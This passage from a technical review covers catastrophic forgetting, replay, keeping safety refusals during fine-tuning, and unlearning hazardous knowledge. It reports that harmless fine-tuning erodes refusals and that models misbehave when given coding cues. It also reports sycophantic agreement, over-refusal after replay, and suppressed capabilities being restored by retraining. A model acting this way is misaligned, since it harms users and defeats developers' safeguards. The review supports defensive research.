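| Generated replay with a teacher (LAMOL) | 52.6% | 63.0% | 11.3% |
| Main network frozen after the first task | 55.0% | 56.6% | 9.0% |
| Earlier method restricting directions (CODE-CL) | 62.1% | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| DeltaHippo | 71.6% | 76.6% | 2.8% |

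The replay method in the table trains on examples the model generates, so the comparison doesn't show that DeltaHippo beats replay of good stored data. The methods also used different learning rates, but DeltaHippo's was the highest, at four times the rate for ordinary fine-tuning, so its advantage doesn't come from a lower rate.

Another experiment shows that the content of the record matters. Kim and Choi paused training after four tasks and taught the fifth under several conditions. When they disconnected the record, accuracy on all the earlier tasks collapsed within the first quarter of the new training. It also collapsed when they rotated the recorded directions but kept the strength of every restriction. In another run, they moved each part of the network exactly as far as DeltaHippo would have, but in the ordinary direction, and accuracy on the old tasks again collapsed. When they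 left only the fourth task out of the record, accuracy fell by 32.0 points on that task and by 2.5 points on the older ones.

The model's accuracy collapsed mostly because it could no longer access what it had learned. Its accuracy on the old relations fell by 80 points or more, but a simple classifier trained on its internal states could still tell those relations apart nearly as well as before. Reconnecting the record didn't bring the answers back, because the record only steers later learning and contains no knowledge of the old tasks.

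Very similar relations need extra protection because they use the same directions. DeltaHippo keeps an average internal state for each old relation and checks whether a new example is closer to that average than the nearest other relation is. If so, it sometimes skips the update, learns from the part of the input that no old relation explains, and limits how much probability the new relation can take over. Without these measures, after the model learned to identify the state or province where a person was born, it ended up missing all 41 test questions about the one where a person lived. With them, it answered an average of 29 correctly. This fits the evidence that new facts interfere most with related old ones.

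DeltaHippo shows that a model can keep an old skill without training on it again, though the experiments tested only classification. Someone still has to choose what to protect. The method's record is empty during the first task, so it contains nothing about what the model learned in pretraining. To protect a model's knowledge of history or chemistry, a developer would first have to run suitable text through the model, and choosing that text is much like choosing what to replay.

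### Learning an ability earlier

How a model first learned an ability also affects how long the ability lasts. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text. For some of the models, they mixed in one copy of part or all of a small collection of text about music. They then trained each model on the music collection until the model stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens about chemistry.

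Just before the chemistry stage, all the models predicted music text about equally well. Afterwards, those with more early exposure to music text predicted it better, although none had rehearsed it during that stage. Testing the models before the chemistry stage would therefore not have shown which ones would retain the skill better. The benefit also appeared for instruction following and in models with a billion weights.

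The models with early exposure had seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues also ran a version in which every model saw the collection exactly once. Moving more of the collection from post-training into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training.

They explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which the strength of each internal feature is a product, a × b. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so if both are zero, neither can grow. In this model, post-training can't create a feature dedicated to music if pretraining didn't start one. It has to alter features that music shares with other subjects, and chemistry training then alters them again. Early exposure to music creates dedicated features that chemistry text never activates, so their gradient is zero during the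 chemistry stage. Real networks don't start with features at exactly zero, but the account matches DeltaHippo's results because in both, old knowledge survives where new inputs don't use its directions.

Replay in one stage can also make a skill last through the next. Mixing 1% general text into the music stage helped the small models keep more of their music knowledge through the chemistry stage, which had no replay. The effect was weaker in the billion-weight models.

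*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar effect on behaviour. The study varied how pretraining text portrayed AI systems, then gave the models identical post-training. Models trained on more text about well-behaved AI showed misaligned behaviour in 9% of cases, while the comparison models did so in 34%. Both groups may have practised good behaviour during post-training, but that training was the same for both, so the difference between them must have lasted from pretraining.

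### When an unrehearsed ability lasts

An ability can survive without being rehearsed, at least over the amounts of training in these experiments. Reinforcement learning on Countdown left a broad set of other abilities intact, while supervised training on the same puzzles lowered the same models' scores on those abilities by around 30 points. DeltaHippo kept relations that were never practised in later tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost most of them.

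An unrehearsed ability is most likely to last when the model can learn the new task by making small changes to what it already does. Reinforcement learning tends to make such changes if the model sometimes succeeds at the task from the start. Supervised training can too, if the demonstrations resemble the model's own answers and the learning rate is low. An ability with its own internal directions, perhaps because the model learned it early in pretraining, is safer than one that shares them with the new task. Abilities are most at risk when the model learned them late and they closely resemble the new material but call for a different answer.

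Refusing harmful requests fits that description fairly well. Models mostly learn to refuse in post-training, and a harmful request can look much like a harmless one that the new training teaches the model to answer.

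## Does replay keep a model's safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and newer models still have the problem. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. Replaying examples of refusal is the obvious remedy. A model that refused everything would pass any test of only harmful requests, so researchers also need to test models on harmless requests that look harmful.

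### Supervised replay and distillation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, ran both kinds of test. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, to which they added the same 500 replay examples. Of these, 350 showed a refusal of a harmful request, and 150 showed a helpful answer to a harmless request that resembled a harmful one. The replay examples came from a public dataset, not from the models' own safety training, but the researchers kept only prompts that the original model already handled correctly.

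The loss had two optional replay terms:

loss = task loss + β × next-token loss on the replay answers + α × squared difference from the original model's logits

Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training: no replay, supervised replay with ordinary next-token training (β = 1), distillation from the original model (α = 1), and both together. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. The last two columns use harmless requests from XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-Hard.

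| Model | Replay | Harmful requests answered | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral | None | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral | Supervised | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral | Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama | Before fine-tuning | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama | None | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
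| Llama | Supervised | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama | Distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Compared with the original Mistral, supervised replay lowered harmful compliance by 51.1 points but raised refusals of the harder harmless requests by 53.4 points. Distillation changed these figures by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, which is a poor result for safety because the original model answered half of the harmful requests. Llama started out much safer but refused most of the harder harmless requests, and distillation preserved both traits. Without replay, Llama answered over six times as many harmful requests as before, but it also refused far fewer harmless ones, so some of the refusals it lost were ones users would not want.

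A rough calculation helps to separate better judgement from greater caution. Before fine-tuning, Mistral avoided giving harmful answers to 47.9% of the harmful requests and refused 13.0% of the harder harmless ones, a gap of 34.9 points. After supervised replay, the figures were 99.0% and 66.4%, a gap of 32.6. By this measure, the model had become much more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. With the easier harmless requests in XSTest, however, the gap grew from 43.1 to 71.0 points. Supervised replay seems to have taught Mistral a coarse distinction that fails on hard cases. (The calculation treats every answer that wasn't harmful as a refusal, which isn't always true.)

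Scores on the three new tasks were similar with either kind of replay, so they did not reveal the over-refusal. Task order mattered a lot without replay. Llama's harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 10.4% when the model learned the science questions first, but averaged 47.7% at the end when the model learned them last. With either kind of replay, both models finished safer than they had started in all six task orders.

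These results come from models of modest size, and automated judges scored every answer. A single-order check on Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, showed the same contrast between supervised replay and distillation. The trade-off also appeared when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weights after fine-tuning. It cut Llama's harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised its refusals of the harder harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%.

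### The refusal direction

Earlier research linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers find this direction by averaging the activity over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Removing the direction from the activity almost eliminated refusals in 13 open models. Measuring how far the direction has turned after fine-tuning might therefore be a way to check a model's safety.

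Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that how much a model's refusal direction changes doesn't reliably show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged direction, Mistral scored 0.976 after distillation, 0.718 after supervised replay and 0.737 after no replay. Despite the similar scores, the model trained with supervised replay answered 1.0% of the harmful requests, while the one trained without replay answered 69.6%. In Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay, so the second model's refusals must have depended mostly on something else. The test used 60 prompts and looked at only one layer, so those refusals may depend on a different direction or a different layer.

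*RefusalGuard* reports that a method designed to preserve this internal structure protects refusals during fine-tuning on mathematics. The two findings are compatible. Keeping the direction fixed tends to preserve the old behaviour, good or bad, but a model whose direction has moved may have become safer or less safe.

### Which safety examples work best

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also changed the mixture while keeping the number of replay examples at 500. For Mistral, in two of the task orders, they used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests instead of the 70:30 split, with both kinds of replay in use. Refusals of the harder harmless requests fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. The test is small, but it supports the weak form of the thesis because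 only the replay material changed.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared safety examples in more detail. They sorted a pool of about 2,500 into four types:

- refusals of harmful requests
- safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive subject
- needless refusals of safe requests
- helpful answers to safe requests

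They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 safety examples, testing four types of safety example separately. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same with all four types. They then tested whether it helps to draw equally from every category of harm, so that no single category, such as theft, dominates the sample. The table shows the average harm score of the model's answers, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe). With no safety examples, the score was 2.37.

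| Selection | 50 examples | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| All harm categories | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| All harm categories, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

With 150 examples, covering all the categories accounts for a little over half of the improvement over random selection, and using only refusals accounts for the rest. Careful selection helps only slightly with 50 examples and hardly at all with 500. Quantity matters more than selection over most of this range, since 250 random examples gave a lower harm score than 150 carefully chosen ones. Selection is therefore most useful when safety examples are scarce or when a developer wants to use few of them. Developers have good reason to use few, because Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added more.

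According to their abstract, the method reduced harmfulness by 41% with only 0.05% more training data. The 0.05% looks like a slip, because the smallest set they tested, 50 examples, is 0.25% of the 20,000 training examples. The 41% matches their best result with 100 examples, a score of 1.39, and 100 examples is 0.5%.

The main experiment may also not have measured forgetting. Pham and colleagues list the model as Llama 2 7B, not its chat version, and the base model had no refusal training to lose. The experiment may instead show which examples teach refusal best. But they repeated the comparison on two instruction-tuned models, and selection again helped. With 100 examples, it lowered the harm score from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama 3 and from 1.09 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5.

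The results on Mistral suggest that a replay mixture should include harmless examples as well as refusals. The harmless examples do little to improve the harm score, but they limit the damage to ordinary use. A developer who ranked examples only by how much they reduce harmful answers would fill the mixture with refusals.

### Safety examples from the model itself

Most developers who adapt an open model can't see the data used to train it to be safe. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model generate a substitute. They prompted it to write safety-related requests and then answer them. They removed duplicates and irrelevant requests, and used a second model to check the answers. Where the first model had complied with a harmful request, they replaced its answer with a safe one. The resulting examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

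The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over fine-tuning on five tasks. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets. Of the models tested, only OLMo 2 has published safety data to compare with.

| Replay material | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| BeaverTails | 31.60 | 14.01 |
| AEGIS | 3.62 | 2.53 |
| The original safety data | – | 0.60 |
| Self-generated, as written | 5.91 | 0.55 |
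| Self-generated, unsafe answers removed | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Self-generated, unsafe answers replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Examples that OLMo 2 generated itself worked as well as the data its developers had used. Llama's own examples hardly helped until the researchers corrected them. Self-generated replay trains a model to repeat its earlier answers, including the bad ones, so, like distillation, it can preserve a model's safety but not improve it. Most of Llama's gain came from learning better answers than it used to give, which is closer to new safety training than to replay.

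The replay share was the same in these runs and only the material differed, so they also provide the comparison needed to test the weak thesis. Llama's rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.58% to 31.60%, a far wider spread than in the earlier experiments on ranking replay examples. Fang and colleagues blame the poor results on low-quality examples in the public datasets. That explains part of the spread, since a model trained on bad answers will give more of them. Still, a developer who picked BeaverTails for its reputation as safety data would have ended up with a much less safe model than one who used no replay.

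More replay sometimes made safety worse. After mathematics training, Llama's rate of harmful answers on one test was 0.86% when self-generated examples made up 10% of the data and 8.07% when they made up 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples add noise. Another possibility is that the larger replay set contained a smaller proportion of corrected examples. The researchers wanted these to make up half of the replay, but less than a tenth of what the models wrote needed correcting, so there may not have been enough.

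Replay usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than one point. Mistral was an exception, with its accuracy falling from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of what pronouns refer to. The main results cover only harmful answers and task accuracy, so they would not show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests more often.

### Keeping refusals without safety examples

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless, and then fine-tuned it on a customer's task. With no protection, the model answered 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 5,000 mathematics problems, but only 6.2% after fine-tuning on 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, so the damage depends heavily on the new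 task.

They tested several ways to prevent this. The most reliable was distillation from the safe model on stored safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the customer's data. This reduced harmful compliance after the mathematics training to 0.5%, but lowered mathematics accuracy by about three points. Distillation worked much better here than for Mistral in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's work, presumably because the model had just been trained to refuse, so it had good behaviour to preserve.

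Another method used no safety examples during fine-tuning. It trained the model to keep its old internal states on the customer's own mathematics problems. The next table shows harmful compliance after mathematics training, including cases where the customer's data contained harmful examples.

| Harmful share of customer data | No protection | Stored safety examples with distillation | Old internal states on customer data |
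|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 76.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 3.5 | 55.6 |
| 30% | 84.8 | 4.8 | 59.9 |

On clean data, the model kept nearly all of its refusals without seeing a harmful request, which is more evidence against the strong thesis. The method also caused less over-refusal than replay. With 10% harmful data, the model refused 3.0% of harmless requests, compared with 14.4% under replay. But once 20% of the data was harmful, the method's protection largely failed, while replay still worked.

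A third method, A-GEM, applies the dot product directly. It computes the gradient on stored safety examples and, when a training step would worsen the model's performance on them, removes the conflicting part of the step. With A-GEM, harmful compliance was 0.9% after training on clean data but 16.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues point out that such methods struggle when two goals directly contradict each other.

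Replay needed few stored safety examples to keep harmful compliance low. When 10% of the data was harmful, cutting the number of stored examples from 250 to 50 raised harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### Making safety robust in advance

All of these methods work only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune it without replay. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the original safety training to reduce the damage from later fine-tuning.

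Standard reinforcement learning maximises the model's average reward. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward among all the models within a given KL divergence of the current one. Searching through all those models would be impossible, but the problem simplifies to a formula that uses only the current model's answers. For each prompt, it maximises:

−λ × log(average of e^(−reward / λ))

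Bad answers lower the score more when λ is small, and the score approaches the ordinary average as λ becomes very large. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.8, while another gets 1 for 85% of its answers and 0 for the rest. The second model has the higher ordinary average, 0.85 compared with 0.80. With λ = 0.2, the first model still scores 0.80, but the second scores only 0.37. The second model already gives some very bad answers, and a modest change in its probabilities could make them common.

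Sabbaghi and colleagues gave Mistral and Qwen models safety training with both methods, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or mathematics without replay. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals. Mistral scored 56.2% on the mathematics test with FRPO and 55.5% with the standard method, so the FRPO models weren't simply harder to train. FRPO also did better in 48 further runs with different learning rates, datasets and amounts of training.

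FRPO also helped a model keep an ability unrelated to safety. Two copies of a Qwen model, one trained with the standard method and one with FRPO, both scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. After both had learned to code equally well, the standard copy's mathematics score had fallen to 42.3% and the FRPO copy's to 64.5%. The benefit depended on λ, and other values left the score between 44.5% and 63.1%.

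FRPO slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it, and its guarantee covers only models that stay within the chosen distance. Someone who deliberately trains a model to be harmful can push it past that distance. When training also replayed new answers from the model to 5% of the safety prompts, the FRPO model kept more of its safety than the standard model did with the same replay, so developers can use FRPO and replay together.

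### Does replay keep a disposition or only the rehearsed form of it?

Developers replay refusals to keep a model's general disposition to avoid harm, but the model might keep only the habit of refusing requests like the ones it practised. Some evidence suggests that it keeps the general disposition. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, after supervised replay, Mistral answered no more than 2% of the harmful requests in each of three collections that hadn't supplied the replay examples. But those were all direct requests in English, and the tests didn't include long conversations or attacks designed to get round the refusals.

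Replay looks weaker when the new training pushes a model towards bad behaviour in general. Training on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one test of replay, Qwen3-8B learned to give harmful medical advice while also training on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, which were meant to confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The bad behaviour still spread beyond medicine, and weighting the examples heavily enough to prevent this made the model worse at the task it was meant to learn. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off.

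As in the Verilog experiment, another source had written the replay text, which probably explains why next-token training on it did worse. A more varied set of safety examples also did better than the narrow one.

A second experiment shows how narrow replay's protection can be. A small Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some of the problems, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Replaying examples in which an assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong divisors. Only corrections of wrong divisors did.

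*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the best method. A KL penalty greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning harder tasks that required it to depart from its usual behaviour. Mixing in carefully selected safety data protected the model and let it learn. The successful mixture used selected examples, while the unsuccessful one used a few hundred that happened to be available, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Both suggest that the choice of data matters more for ordinary replay than for a KL penalty.

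A model fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data may pass the usual tests but still misbehave on prompts that resemble the harmful data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation, then asked them open questions such as how to make money quickly. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. But when told to answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Models trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations also did well on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt contained hints of code.

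In these models, the good examples seem to have taught good behaviour in ordinary conversation, while the bad behaviour remained available in the context where the models had learned it. Dubiński and colleagues note that mixing in good examples still helped, since it made misaligned answers rarer even with the coding cue. Their training data also deliberately included bad examples, and nobody has shown that harmless fine-tuning leaves a similar difference in behaviour between contexts. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code and replays refusals in ordinary conversation could easily check for one by making the same harmful requests as plain questions and in the format of the coding data, then comparing how often the model refuses.

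## Can leaving a capability out of rehearsal remove it?

A developer might hope to remove a hazardous capability by replaying only what the model should keep and letting further training wear away the rest. If the model then stops answering questions about the hazardous subject, training may have erased the knowledge from its weights or only made it inaccessible. Erasure would make the model safer, but if somebody could restore access to the knowledge, the model may only look safer.

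### How quickly lost answers come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment in which they knew exactly when the model had learned each fact. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They first trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it to use the facts it had without adding new ones. Finally, they trained it to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

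Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of the final stage. The model had taken 80,000 steps of pretraining to learn those facts, so Zheng and colleagues doubted that 150 steps could have erased them. They took copies of the model from many points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from those 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of the final stage scored 96%.

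Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a given task. At the start of the final stage, the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as learning the old task had, and later steps changed them in a different one. They summarize performance as task alignment plus underlying knowledge, but a product would describe it better, since a model that lacks either one gets the answers wrong.

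Replaying 20% of the real old questions repaired much of the damage: final accuracy on the original people was 77%, compared with 11% without replay. Freezing the model's lower layers, with no old data, gave 44%. Replay that the model generated itself gave only 19%. Fewer than a fifth of the generated examples remained after the researchers discarded those that were malformed, repeated or didn't match any real person, so a model that generates its own replay data can evidently rehearse false facts.

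The same thing happens with refusals. Hostile fine-tuning had reduced a Llama 2 chat model's refusal rate on a standard test from 100% to zero. Zheng and colleagues then trained the model on just ten examples of refusing, and the rate returned to about 99%. This suggests that developers can restore a lost safety behaviour with little data, but also that a dangerous skill may be recoverable when it appears to be gone.

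### Two tests for what remains

Before this experiment, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning mostly leaves old abilities intact and adds a thin layer of new computation over them, which they called a "wrapper". In one experiment, they trained a small model to count certain letters in a string, including the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could succeed by counting the a's as before and adding one. The fine-tuned model stopped reporting the number of a's, but when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, it reported them again.

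They also used two tests that researchers now commonly apply to forgotten or removed abilities. In the first, researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the old answer from the activations of one of the model's layers. Jain and colleagues could still recover the number of a's this way, especially after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. The classifier that recovered old relations from models without DeltaHippo's protection worked on the same principle.

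A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be able to use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

The second test is to train the model on the old task again and measure how fast it improves. Any model can learn an easy task quickly, so the test needs a comparison with a model that never had the ability. In the hardest case for recovery, Jain and colleagues' model relearned to count a's in about 3,000 steps, while a model that had only ever learned to count b's took 4,500. In easier cases, the original ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues' retraining test is stricter in one respect, because the model can't pass by learning the tested facts from scratch.

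### Forgetting everything outside a chosen set

Most methods for removing knowledge from a trained model, known as unlearning, start with a list of what to remove. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, instead list only what to keep. This looks like removal by omission, but the method also actively trains the model to forget everything else:

loss = λ × average of log p(x) over the model's own text + (1 − λ) × average of −log p(y) over the text to keep

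Here p is the probability that the model gives to a text, and λ balances forgetting against retention. The second term is ordinary next-token training. The first is lowest when every possible next token is equally likely, so minimising it flattens the model's predictions until they contain no information. For example, if a model gives its only two possible words probabilities of 70% and 30%, the average log-probability, weighted by those probabilities, is −0.61. At 50% each, it falls to −0.69.

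An earlier calculation showed that training on a model's own fresh text has no effect on average if every sample has equal weight. The gradient of the forgetting term instead weights each sample by its log-probability. Training on this term lowers the probability of texts that are more likely than average under the model and raises the probability of the rest, so the effects no longer cancel.

Sasaki and colleagues applied the method to Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping either medical or mathematical instructions. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.2 3B when medical instructions were kept. The harmful requests come from two collections, and the jailbreaks wrap similar requests in prompts meant to bypass refusals.

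| Model | Medical questions correct | Harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9 | 2.0 and 4.6 | 18.1 and 10.2 |
| Medical fine-tuning only | 45.0 | 9.0 and 18.9 | 60.3 and 58.9 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 44.7 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.1 and 0.2 |

The method kept the medical ability and almost eliminated harmful answers. This success comes partly from a rule outside the network that returns a fixed refusal whenever the model's predictions are close enough to uniform.

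But the models lose nearly everything else they could do. The same Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 18.5% to zero, and the largest OLMo model's fell from 71.3% to 0.4%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the OLMo model fell from 44.2% to 23.1%. This might suit a hospital that needs only a medical assistant, but it would ruin a general-purpose assistant.

The forgetting was also uneven. The model often remained able to answer questions about health and biology because it represented them much as it did the medical material, whereas its representations of the harmful requests were far from medicine. That is reassuring for requests about topics such as theft, but dangerous knowledge of pathogens is much closer to medicine, so a medical model might well keep it. These tests used general collections of harmful requests, so they give little evidence about whether it would.

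Knowledge that developers remove after pretraining can also return when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Sasaki and colleagues conclude from such a result that their method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

### Distilling into a fresh network

A model may still have an ability even when its outputs show no trace of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with two models of 100 million weights. One had learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each, and the other only English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until their predictions hardly differed. When both models then trained on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

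Lee and colleagues also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to match the English-only model. This network later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean came from their starting weights.

The loss in distillation depends only on predictions, so the bilingual student could reduce it to almost zero by learning to block its Korean, much like adding one of Jain and colleagues' wrappers. Once the outputs matched, the gradient was close to zero, and further training did almost nothing to remove the underlying knowledge. The fresh student started with no Korean and could have learned it only from its teacher's predictions, which contained almost nothing about how Korean works.

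Developers normally don't have a model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues first suppressed the ability with an existing unlearning method, then distilled the suppressed model (the teacher) into a fresh network (the student). The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, the method worked less well with a teacher that still solved 6.8% of such problems than with one that solved 1.3%.

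Training a network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and letting distillation repair it:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student starts with 40% of each old weight plus a little noise. A larger α removes the ability more thoroughly but requires more distillation afterwards. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

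Results were weaker on a realistic case. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons that isn't itself dangerous. Lee and colleagues' method made Gemma 2 2B slower to relearn this material, but the model's average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slower relearning and MMLU score. The researchers blame the small amount of distillation, which used 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining.

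Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and suppressing a hazardous capability first would add little to the cost. Distillation stages that combine skills are different. In GLM-5, for example, the student has already been trained, like the bilingual network, so an ability that none of its teachers shows could remain in its weights.

### Never teaching the material

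The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model should be to leave it out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version removed all of these, 8 or 9% of the documents, and the other passed them to a small classifier that selected which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

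The researchers measured the result with the biology part of WMDP, but found that a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test that presented each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

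The filtered models resisted deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens of biology text related to the removed subjects. The safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Harmless fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores. Filtering didn't, however, stop the models from using relevant information in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up what the filtering had removed. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination that the team tested withstood every attack.

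In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered material out of the pretraining data and also trained the model against it during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed the most medical fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which raises the model's loss on them.

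To measure resistance to retraining, the researchers trained each model on medical abstracts and articles from PubMed until it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on all the data. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Removing individual medical words and phrases | 0.16 | 0.23 |
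| Removing documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. But retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the number used in pretraining, so suppression is a small obstacle.

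The figure for filtering alone seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. This may be because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and common vocabulary, which takes little text, whereas answering questions about specialised biology requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's own results fit this explanation, since their suppressed model caught up with the filtered one on PubMed text but still did worse on medical exam questions. The models also differed in size and in how much of the relevant material the filters caught.

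One of their side experiments shows why a bad score is poor evidence of erasure. Gradient ascent and ordinary pretraining normally kept separate running averages in the optimiser. When they shared these averages, a model with 224 million weights finished pretraining with a loss on medical text 25.2 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 when the averages were separate. Yet the model with the higher loss needed less retraining to catch up on medicine. Sharing the averages also did more damage to the neighbouring subject of biology, where loss rose by 54.1 instead of 2.0.

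### Why related expertise suffers

The formula for interference explains why neighbouring subjects are at risk. Gradient ascent on hazardous material reverses the sign of the training step, so for any other skill:

change in the skill's loss ≈ +η × (g_skill · g_hazard)

Removing hazardous knowledge also makes a model worse at legitimate work if the gradients for the two have a positive dot product, as they probably do for vaccine research and the study of dangerous viruses.

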